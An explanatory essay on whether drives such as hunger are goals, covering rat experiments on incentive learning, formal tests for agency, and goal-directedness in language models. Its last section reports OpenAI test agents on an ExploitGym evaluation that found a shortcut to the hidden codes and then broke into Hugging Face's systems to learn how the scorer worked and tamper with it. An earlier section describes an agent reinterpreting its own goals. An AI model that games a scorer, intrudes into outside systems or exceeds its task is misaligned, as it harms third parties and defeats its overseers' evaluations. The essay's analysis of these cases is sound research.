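People seem to lack such a wrapper. Their goals change, and they often welcome the change, yet humans became far more capable than other apes. nostalgebraist accepted that a system with a fixed goal would protect it, but pointed out that this doesn't explain how the system would come to have one. Whether a system has a wrapper matters for safety, because a system without one might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion.

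One reply in the same discussion is that goals tend to become stable because stable agents get more done. In its example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice turns a switch on, werewolf Alice turns it off, and both waste their effort. Each would like to restrain the other, but they could also agree on a compromise and keep to it. Either way, the conflict gives them a reason to settle on one fixed set of goals.

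Another reply is that we should expect goals to keep changing. Someone with ordinary values such as kindness and honesty may get little help from them in deciding which charity to support. She considers utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being, but it conflicts with her existing values in familiar situations. She then modifies it until the conflict is tolerable. On this view, learning machines would go through something similar, so their existing values would help to select new ones.

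Some designs combine revision with a fixed aim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning about it. Such a machine might assign a 95% probability to fetching coffee having a value of 1 and a 5% probability to its being catastrophic, with a value of −10²⁵. The expected value is then about −5 × 10²³, so the machine investigates instead of fetching the coffee. It revises its estimate of what is valuable without reconsidering its aim of serving people's wishes.

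*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025) argues that systems built from large language models may come to reinterpret even their highest goals. Herd imagines an AI agent compiling product reviews for a user. After each step, the agent asks why it was doing that step, to keep track of the larger task. Eventually the answer is that the user requested it. The agent might stop asking and hand over the results, or it might ask why it follows users' requests at all.

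Herd accepts that an agent has little reason to replace its highest goal, since abandoning that goal won't achieve it. But he thinks the agent has good reason to understand the goal better, especially if training has left it imprecise. The agent might conclude that being helpful just means following suggestions in its recent text, and that it could write those suggestions itself. Whether this counts as a new goal depends partly on definitions. The agent may only have changed its belief about what its goal was, but its behaviour could change as much as if it had adopted a new one.

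Training doesn't clearly prevent this. Developers penalise a model that abandons its task, but the penalties end once it stops doing so in training. Herd infers that the pressure to stay on task will be only just strong enough for the situations the model saw in training, and that unfamiliar ones could overcome it. The same training also rewards careful thought about what a request means, which is close to the kind of thinking that worries him.

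Herd also thinks that people have a safeguard that language models lack. Human brains have built-in mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which keep working whatever a person concludes about her values, just as the hunger striker stays hungry whatever her arguments for fasting. A language model has no comparable mechanisms, so he thinks it is freer to reason its way to a new interpretation. He may be underestimating training, which could fix a tendency to follow instructions so firmly that the model keeps it even after questioning it.

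As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that directly tested what happens when models reason about their goals. The closest, by Lucassen and colleagues in 2024, examined whether GPT-4-generation models moved sensibly from a subgoal to the goal it served. Herd also held one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, in which the model followed most of his arguments but needed a lot of prompting to explore them in depth. Partly unprompted, it raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

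## Experiments on whether drives steer choices directly

A drive might also fail to be a goal because of how it affects choices. When a person gets hungry, food might become worth more to her at once, as it does in the toy agent. Or hunger might not change how hard she works for a food until she has eaten it while hungry and learned how good it is in that state. Hunger functions much like a goal if it sets the value of outcomes directly, but if it affects her choices only through what she has learned, it seems more like a way of learning what outcomes are worth.

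These possibilities are hard to tell apart in people, who have eaten most foods both when hungry and when full. Psychologists have therefore studied them mainly in laboratory rats, because they can give a rat food it has never tasted.

### Dickinson's two tests

Anthony Dickinson, the psychologist whose tests Okasha mentions, counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to the current value of its outcome and to whether the action causes that outcome. Rodents, primates and some birds are sensitive to both, according to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*.

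To test sensitivity to causation, an experimenter can give away the food that a rat has been working for. Suppose that a rat gets a pellet in 30% of the ten-second periods in which it presses a lever, and never gets one otherwise. The experimenter then starts dropping free pellets in 30% of the periods in which the rat doesn't press. The difference that pressing makes is:

P(pellet if the rat presses) − P(pellet if it doesn't)

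The probability of a pellet after a press minus the probability of one without a press falls from 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, so a habit of pressing could continue, but a rat that presses to get pellets should press less.

The test of value is called outcome devaluation. After the rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food worse, then returns the rat to the lever with the food supply disconnected. If pressing still delivered the food, eating it could teach the rat to press less. Without food, any drop in pressing has to come from what the rat already knows.

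Adams and Dickinson ran this test in 1981, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, and injections of lithium chloride then made them ill after they ate the pellets. They later pressed less than rats that had been made ill at other times, so they passed the test. Rats with a lot of practice often fail it because they press at the same rate whatever has happened to the food, which psychologists call a habit.

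These tests exclude Nagel's troublesome marble, because the bottom of the bowl has no value for the marble that an experimenter could change.

### Illness without retasting

The rats in the 1981 experiment fell ill several times, so they tasted the pellets again after the first illness. Balleine and Dickinson wanted to know whether this mattered. In 1991 they taught thirsty rats to press for a sugar solution in a single session, and gave each rat only one injection. Some had it immediately, while others had it after a delay long enough to prevent an aversion to sugar. Before the test, half of each group drank the sugar solution again and half drank water. *Preference vs Aversion* describes the four groups:

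| Injection | Drink before the test | Did the rats press less? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sugar solution | Yes |
| Immediate | Water | No |
| Delayed | Sugar solution | No |
| Delayed | Water | No |

The rats in the second row had an aversion to sugar but kept working for it. To reach the sugar, a rat also had to push open a panel in front of the food tray. Balleine and colleagues report that rats with the aversion did this less often, whether or not they had tasted the sugar again. Balleine and Dickinson regarded the retasting as incentive learning, because the rats learned from it how bad the sugar had become.

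If "current value" means how much the rats in the second row would enjoy the sugar, they failed Dickinson's test of value, since they were working for something that would disgust them. They passed if it means the value they assigned to the sugar, which they had not yet lowered. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, adopt the second meaning. On their account, the rats resemble a woman walking to a café that has hired a terrible cook since her last visit. She is pursuing a goal based on an outdated opinion of the food.

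### Foods that rats had never eaten hungry

In 1992 Balleine taught rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food that was new to them, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. As *Animal emotion* explains, he then made some of them hungry and tested them all when the lever no longer delivered food. The hungry rats pressed the lever no more than the others unless they had already eaten the new food while hungry.

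He found the same pattern in the opposite direction. Rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing just as fast after free access to ordinary food, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

Lopez and colleagues repeated this second experiment with thirst, and give figures. They used 32 rats in four groups of eight. For six days, the rats alternated between having free access to water and going 22.5 hours without it. Half the rats tasted a sweet or starchy solution on their thirsty days, and half on the other days. All of them then learned to press for it while thirsty. Before the test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. The last column shows how much they pressed in the test, as a percentage of their pressing in the final training session:

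| State when first tasting the solution | State at the test | Pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the first group differed reliably from the rest. Rats that were no longer thirsty but had never tasted the solution in that state worked for it at least as hard as thirsty rats did. The groups were small and the other three percentages varied a lot, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

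A second experiment tested whether the rats were using their knowledge of what each action earned. Each of 24 rats tasted one solution while thirsty and another while not thirsty, then learned to earn one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. When tested with plenty of water, the rats performed the action that had earned the solution they had tasted while not thirsty less often than the other action. A general loss of energy would have reduced both actions equally.

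Later studies also found this effect. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* replicated Balleine's finding in rats that became less hungry, and found that the size of the effect depended on how much the rats had practised. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice, although one group had only five animals and some differences were of borderline significance.

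In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine concluded that drives don't directly set the value of a goal, and that an animal has to learn how good each outcome is in each motivational state. They saw this as an advantage because it frees goal-directed actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation", a phrase that *An Interface Problem* quotes. The same source suggests that this need to learn is why rats and people are aware of hunger and disgust, since what an animal feels as it tastes something can correct its preferences.

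There are exceptions. Thirsty rats learned two actions, one for a sugar solution and the other for salt water. When they later became hungry, they worked harder at the action that had earned sugar, without tasting the sugar again. Thirst has also increased lever pressing for very dilute sugar water in rats that had never drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that such a dilute solution tastes like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If so, this second exception fits their theory, but it also shows how hard it is to be sure an animal has had no relevant experience.

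*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, says that people and other animals who have eaten their fill of a food won't work for it even the first time they get the chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict incentive learning, because eating a food until it is no longer pleasant is itself a way of learning its value when full. Most adults have also done this many times with familiar foods. In a fair test, people would learn to work for a completely new food while hungry, fill up on something else, and then choose whether to keep working for the new food.

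### Actions close to the food

Hunger made Balleine's rats visit the food tray more often, but it did not make them press the lever any faster. Rats that were full pressed eagerly for food but then seldom went to the tray to look for it.

A result from Robert Rescorla seemed to conflict with the 1991 study. His rats worked less for a food after it had been paired with illness once, even though they had not tasted it since. But his apparatus had no panel over the tray, so pressing the lever was one of the last things a rat did before eating. Perhaps a drive or an aversion directly affects what an animal does just before it gets the food, and affects earlier actions only through learning.

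Balleine and colleagues tested this by requiring rats to perform two actions in order to get sugar. Half the rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half had to do the reverse. In the first experiment, eight rats received an injection immediately after earning sugar, which gave them an aversion to it, and eight received the injection six hours later. The next day, with no sugar available, the two injection groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats with the aversion performed the second action less. When the actions earned sugar again, these rats soon performed both actions less.

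In the second experiment, all 16 rats received an immediate injection. Half then tasted the sugar again, with the lever and chain out of reach. These rats performed the first action less often than the others, but the retasting made no difference to the second action, which was already infrequent in both groups.

A single process could explain these results. The last action may be associated with the sugar's most noticeable features, and the earlier one with its fainter features. Illness might first make the animal dislike the noticeable features, and retasting might then make it dislike the rest. Balleine and colleagues also consider a two-process explanation. In a Pavlovian process, a sight or sound that predicts food draws the animal towards it. In an instrumental process, the animal acts on the value it has learned for the outcome.

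Studies of brain damage suggest that food cues and devaluation affect behaviour through separate processes. Damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, stopped food cues from affecting how much rats worked but left their sensitivity to devaluation intact. Damage to a neighbouring part removed their sensitivity to devaluation but left the effect of food cues intact.

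### A sudden appetite for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that a drive can reverse an animal's response to a cue before the animal has any chance to learn. They trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. A tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth, whether or not the rat pressed the lever. A second lever signalled sugar in the same way, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

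One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day the salt lever appeared without any solution. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever.

Until then, the rats had always found that solution disgusting. When they tasted it later that day, they made far more of the tongue movements that indicate enjoyment. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted such a strong solution again.

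Robinson and Berridge explain the reversal with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009):

attraction of the cue = (r + log κ) + γV

Here r is the value the animal has learned from past experience, and κ represents its current bodily state. V is the value of what comes later, and γ discounts it for the delay. Suppose r is −3 and V is 0. In the rat's normal state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the attraction is −3. If the appetite for salt raises κ to 150, its logarithm is about 5 and the attraction rises to about +2.

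The bodily state has to add to the lever's learned value, because addition can turn a negative value positive. If the bodily state multiplied the learned value, as hunger does in the toy agent, a factor of 150 would only make the lever more repellent.

Other research shows that responses to the taste itself change in the same way. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt reduced the activity of rats' dopamine cells below its normal level, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such responses with a built-in drive that measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In a simple version, the reward is how much the drive falls. If a rat needs no sodium, drinking 3 units takes it 3 units away from its ideal, for a reward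 of −3. If it is 5 units short, the same amount leaves it 2 units short, for a reward of 5 − 2 = 3. This rule explains why the taste becomes rewarding, but Robinson and Berridge's rats were attracted to the lever before they tasted anything.

Robinson and Berridge suggest that the salt lever called up a memory of saltiness, which the rats' new state made attractive. They contrast this with earlier studies in which rats with a new appetite for salt did not perform actions that would have got them salt. They acknowledge that learning to like the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to become attracted to the salt lever.

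### Byrnes's reconciliation

Steven Byrnes thinks these results fit together if the learning subsystem in his model of the brain makes two kinds of prediction. It makes a general forecast of how good a plan is, learned from how good similar plans were in the past, and specific forecasts about the body, such as that a salty taste is coming. The steering subsystem responds to the specific forecasts by innate rules. One rule might be to treat the current plan as good if sodium is low and salt is coming.

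On this account, the rats in the salt experiment already expected salt whenever the lever appeared. After the injection, the steering subsystem responded differently to the same expectation, so the rats needed no new experience of salt.

A rat working for food has to press a lever, walk to the tray and open it. Byrnes proposes that the specific forecasts fade quickly over time and across intervening steps, while the general forecast reaches much further. At the lever, the steering subsystem therefore gets little information that food is coming, and the rat relies on a general forecast it learned in a different state. As the rat approaches the tray, the specific forecasts strengthen and its current hunger controls its behavior. So a full rat can press eagerly but lose interest on the way to the food.

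Dickinson has described a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, and later drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

An older salt experiment is harder for Byrnes to explain because the rats had to press a lever before walking to a drink, and they pressed it more as soon as they acquired an appetite for salt. But Dickinson and a colleague later varied which drink the lever produced. Some rats had earned salt water by pressing it and received plain water for free, while for others the drinks were swapped. With a new appetite for salt, both groups pressed equally often, so their pressing failed Dickinson's test of causation. Byrnes suggests that just being in the chamber made the rats expect salt, which made almost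 any action seem worth trying, and the lever was the obvious thing to use.

Byrnes's proposal explains a lot with one assumption about how far forecasts reach, but he accepts that salt and sugar might simply work differently. He also points out that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt and tasted a little in their food, and could have generalised from that experience. Experimenters could test his proposal by leaving a gap between the lever's appearance and the salt during training. If he is right, the sudden attraction should weaken as the gap grows.

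### Implications for the five views

The experiments provide good evidence that drives influence behaviour by more than one route, but they don't show which route involves a goal. Some brain injuries impair a person's speech and spare her understanding, while others do the reverse. Neurologists can infer that speech and understanding rely on different mechanisms, but not that only one of them is her real knowledge of the language. Similarly, a philosopher could accept every result and still say that a rat's goal is whatever its learned values favour, or whatever its drives make attractive.

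Incentive learning is the strongest evidence for the view that drives only shape goals. Hunger made no difference to how hard Balleine's rats worked for a new food until they had eaten it while hungry. The salt experiment counts against the simplest form of this view, because everything the rats had learned about the lever gave them reason to avoid it. Defenders can reply that the rats' approach to the lever was not goal-directed, since it never affected whether they got salt. This reply is fair by Dickinson's standard, but it protects only the claim that drives don't directly control goal-directed actions, not the broader claim that drives influence behaviour only through learned values.

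Philosophers who regard intrinsic desires as basic goals can attribute the lever pressing to ignorance about means. The hungry rats may have wanted food more than before but not learned that these pellets were especially good at satisfying hunger. The reward theory of desire can accommodate this, because it allows an animal to learn how rewarding a thing is. The explanation works less well for the full rats, which kept pressing for pellets they showed little interest in collecting. If the desire for food was the goal behind the pressing, the pressing should have declined with the desire.

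The experiments support a distinction between drives and learned values more clearly than one between desires and decisions. Butlin uses the results to separate drives from desires, and they are also consistent with the view that goals come from decisions. But pressing a lever because of a learned value need not involve a decision in Bratman's sense. The toy agent with learned estimates also kept eating after its hunger had dropped, even though it formed no plans.

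These experiments also do little to show that a drive belongs only to a part of the animal. A rat that runs to a lever and gnaws it acts with its whole body, unlike a kidney regulating water. Rats presumably can't reject one of their wants as alien, so on the lenient version of the whole-agent view, both the attraction to the tray and the learned value of the food can give the rat goals.

The most interesting case for the view that the answer depends on the level of description is a full rat that presses a lever for food and then leaves the food in the tray. We can predict its behaviour better by treating it as two systems with different information than as a single agent. We would expect a single agent to collect the food if it wanted it, and not to press if it didn't. Once the rat has eaten the pellets while full, it presses less as well as visiting the tray less, and we can again describe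 it as one animal that isn't hungry.

Most human meals resemble this last case. A hunger striker has eaten bread while hungry thousands of times. Even if hunger can affect her choices only through learned values, she learned those values long ago, so bread can become more valuable to her as soon as she gets hungry.

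## Whether behaviour or internal structure can show whose goal it is

On the twentieth day of her fast, a hunger striker eats a bread roll. A friend concludes that she wanted food more than she wanted to continue the strike. Her doctor thinks she still wanted the strike more, and that exhaustion made her act against her goal. Both explanations fit what she did. Further evidence from her behaviour in other situations or from inside her brain might favour one of them.

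### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle disputes like this. They consider machines that would learn what people want by watching them. Such a machine can observe only a person's actions, but it has to infer both what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions.

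A reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. Her policy, π, is what she does in each situation. A planner, p, takes in a reward function and gives out a policy, so it contains all her good sense and all her biases. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner could produce π regardless of which reward function it received. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

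Suppose that the striker can either refuse a tray of food or eat from it, and that she refuses. Three possible explanations are:

| Explanation | Value of refusing | Value of eating | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher value | Refuses |
| (−p, −R) | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower value | Refuses |
| (q, 0) | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the values are | Refuses |

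According to (p, R), she wants to fast and chooses sensibly. According to (−p, −R), she wants to eat and chooses perversely. The planner −p treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, so the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Under (q, 0), she has no goals. Watching her in more situations wouldn't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), because the minus signs cancel every time. The two pairs would make the same prediction if a guard brought cake or the authorities gave in.

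Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The perverse explanation reverses both the planner and the reward function, which adds very little to the program, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation without goals is close to the simplest possible, since it contains little more than the policy itself.

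A realistic explanation is probably longer than that, because it has to include the size of each human bias. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and their results about simplicity depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

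Yet people often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The friend assumes that people generally do what they most want, whereas the doctor assumes that exhausted people often don't.

The proof is about policies, so evidence from inside an agent could still help. An engineer who opens up the toy agent will find a rule that adds points for food and a planner that picks the highest score. Neither contains a minus sign, which is a good reason to reject the perverse explanation. But looking inside doesn't by itself decide between the five views, which disagree about the toy agent even though we know exactly how it works.

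### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that relies on experiments as well as observation. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

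Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and it slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will try to go left.

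In outline, the test has five steps:

1. The experimenter lists the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. She also lists the rule behind each one, such as the chance of slipping.
2. She changes one rule while keeping the others fixed, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and sees whether its way of choosing changes.
3. She finds out what the mouse values for its own sake by cutting the link between each variable and whatever it affects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, so its position was only a means.
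4. She cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its effects. If the mouse now stops adapting, it was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.
5. She labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as what the decision is for, and assigns both to the same agent.

This procedure lets an experimenter test whether a desire is intrinsic or instrumental, but the result depends on which variables she lists. Kenton and colleagues point out that if she leaves out the thing an agent values, the test will instead pick out whatever leads directly to it. If the mouse eats cheese only to relieve its hunger, and she has not listed hunger, the cheese will look like an end in itself.

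The toy agent's scoring part fails the test by itself, because its rule stays the same whatever its actions bring about, but it passes when combined with the planner. If exploring began to bring 3 units of food and eating brought none, the agent would explore at hunger 6, provided the planner had information about the change. So the test can count food as a goal of the whole agent even though nothing in the agent can alter the rule that gives food its value.

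The test also seems to count food as one of the hunger striker's goals. As long as refusing food puts pressure on the authorities, it makes no difference to her whether the bread would satisfy her hunger. But the full procedure repeats each change under every setting of the other rules, including those where refusing food achieves nothing. In those settings she would eat, and she would choose bread that satisfied her hunger over bread that didn't. Someone who thinks that goals come from decisions can reply that she would pursue food in those circumstances but isn't pursuing it now.

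Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, but the proof assumes that every agent does whatever best serves its ends. That assumption excludes both the perverse planner and the doctor's explanation of the bread roll, so the test can't be used to decide between the doctor and the friend.

A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it are an agent together. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. These systems stop adapting once training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced a different system.

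By the same reasoning, hunger and the evolution that produced it might together be an agent, since natural selection would have produced a different drive if food had been useless. But this concerns hunger's function rather than anyone's goals, because the system that adapts includes many generations of ancestors.

### An actor and a critic

Some reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses the predictions to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues describe what each part is trying to maximise:

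actor: predicted reward for the chosen action

critic: −(actual reward − predicted reward)²

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 6 for eating and 5 for exploring, so the actor eats. If the actual reward is 4, the critic scores −(4 − 6)² = −4. It would have scored 0, the highest possible score, by predicting 4. The critic's score therefore depends on the accuracy of its prediction, not on the size of the reward.

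The test identifies two agents, the actor and the critic. If an experimenter changes what the actions do, the critic learns to make different predictions. The actor's choices also change, but only because the predictions have changed. If the experimenter keeps the critic's predictions fixed, the actor chooses as before. Neither agent has the actual reward as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues also draw a simpler diagram of the same system, which leaves out the predictions and shows only the action, its effects and the reward. This diagram has a single agent, whose goal is reward. They consider both diagrams accurate. But they reject a diagram that includes the critic's predictions and treats only the critic as an agent, because someone using it to check whether the system is safe could wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to affect the reward.

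This supports the view that the answer depends on the level of description, without appealing to anyone's convenience. It also suggests that a fixed drive such as hunger is less like the critic, which learns, than like the fixed rule that determines the reward. That rule belongs to neither agent in the detailed diagram, but it defines the whole system's goal in the simpler one.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

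MacDermott and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a score for how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour, building on Dennett's intentional stance. They calculate the score in four steps:

1. They choose a utility function to test, such as one that gives +1 for getting cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. They work out how an agent with that utility function would behave at each level of skill, assuming as little else about it as possible. For a single choice, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents skill.
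3. They find the value of β that best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. They compare these predictions with random guessing.

For a single choice, the score is

average log P(action) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)

Here P(action) is the probability the model assigned to the action the agent took. Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

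The toy agent shows how much the result depends on when someone observes the agent. With its original two plans, it always explores at hunger 1 and always eats at hunger 6. Its scores are:

| Utility function | Observed only at hunger 1 | Observed only at hunger 6 | Observed equally often at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of food | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Amount of novelty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The full scoring rule | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

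Someone who watched the agent only at hunger 6 could not tell whether it valued food alone or followed the full rule. Over a wider range of hunger, only the full rule predicts its choices. Judged by how well it predicts behaviour, a fixed drive is at least as good a candidate for a goal as a decision, because it still predicts behaviour after the agent changes its plans.

The agent also scores 0.69 for pursuing food at hunger 1, even though it never eats then, because the measure gives the same score to reliably avoiding something as to reliably pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could make the score negative whenever an agent does worse than chance. But this would assume that agents try to do well by their own goals, the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to supply.

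The measure is worse at separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as highly for pursuing the step as for pursuing the outcome. So if eating is the only way to relieve hunger, a person who seeks relief will score at least as highly for pursuing food. Kenton and colleagues' method could separate the two goals by stopping food from relieving hunger.

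The score also depends on how hard a goal is to achieve. In an experiment on a small simulated grid, an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. An agent that took the best route scored 37.8 for pursuing its reward when the goal area was one square long, but only 21.4 when it was two squares long. A larger goal area is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. Similarly, walking ten miles for bread is better evidence of wanting food than taking a biscuit from a nearby plate.

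The measure can't identify the owner of a goal on its own, because the researcher has to choose which variables to treat as decisions, such as a woman's actions or the firing of her AgRP neurons. MacDermott and colleagues accept that this choice matters a great deal. They make a similar criticism of *Discovering Agents*, whose procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the researcher lists the rules behind the variables as separate variables. They think that understanding a system's internal workings might eventually be a more reliable way to identify its goals than observing its behaviour.

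### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or internal structure can be used to measure goals objectively. A mouse that heads for some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want the cheese now or be content to have it tomorrow. Every measure needs a precise goal to test, but some more precise goal would always fit the same behaviour.

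Experiments can rule out many of these possibilities. If the mouse ignores a second piece of cheese, for example, it probably doesn't want just any cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this process has no natural end, but a researcher does not need to finish it to learn whether a hungry mouse is after calories or taste.

Their objection about interaction is more serious. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. People and many AI agents usually act among others who are also guessing at their goals.

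Researchers who look inside a system often train a probe, a small classifier that detects some property of a network from its internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that two networks could pursue the same goal by different means, so a probe trained on one might fail on the other. A system may also lack a complete representation of its goal. For instance, a mouse could learn to find cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

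To test the idea, the researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given enough examples to judge by, both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance.

This is weak evidence against probes in general. The networks only classified data points and did not act on an environment, so it is doubtful that they had goals for a probe to find. The probes also used the networks' raw weights, whereas the earlier work by Xu and Rivera, which Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, used activations, the internal states a network produces as it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure could be due to the kind of probe they used.

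El-Gaby and colleagues studied mice whose brains represented how far they had got through a task, without having to represent the goal itself. If hunger works like this, a scientist could search an animal's brain for a representation of food as the goal and find nothing, even though the animal reliably makes its way to food. If a probe finds no representation of a goal, that is therefore poor evidence that the agent lacks the goal.

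### Goals in language models

Developers of language models face a practical version of this problem. Training rewards a model for some outputs, and users then give it instructions. The model's goal might be to get the reward, to follow the instructions or to do something else, and these goals often lead to the same behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a test that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 for separating a model's goals from its abilities. Researchers first measure what a model can do in controlled settings. From this they calculate how well it would do on a larger task if it made full use of its abilities, and they compare that with its actual performance. If a model succeeds at each of two independent steps 90% of the time, it should complete a task that needs both steps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If it completes the task only 50% of the time, it may not be making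 full use of its abilities.

This is a sensible way to find out how fully a model commits to a task, but it doesn't show why. A model that wanted to follow its instructions and one that wanted a high score could both do as well as their abilities allowed. To tell them apart, researchers need a situation in which following the instructions and getting a high score require different actions.

Other researchers have read the reasoning that models write as they work and found models forming goals that depart from their instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that interpreting this reasoning is subjective, and that models may not behave the same way outside artificial tests.

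### The motive of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. One question in the report, which METR (2026) also published, was why agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks.

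OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to obtain hidden codes. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents soon found a way to produce the codes without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected how they had got the codes. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some were looking for answers to particular tasks, or for shared computers and passwords.

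The evidence for this motive was the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, in about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. If an agent writes that an action is outside its task and then takes it anyway, it is probably not aiming only to follow its instructions. Wanting the codes doesn't explain much either, since the agents already had a general way to produce them. A wish to get a good score, or at least to avoid failing, explains both facts.

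The agents feared that the scorer would check how they had obtained a code. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which did not check this, and that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores. OpenAI described the agents as reward-seeking. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose would not detect this motive if a researcher applied it to the actual scores, because it gives zero for pursuing anything that an agent's choices cannot affect. To detect it, she would need to know what the agents believed about the scorer, which their chain of thought showed.

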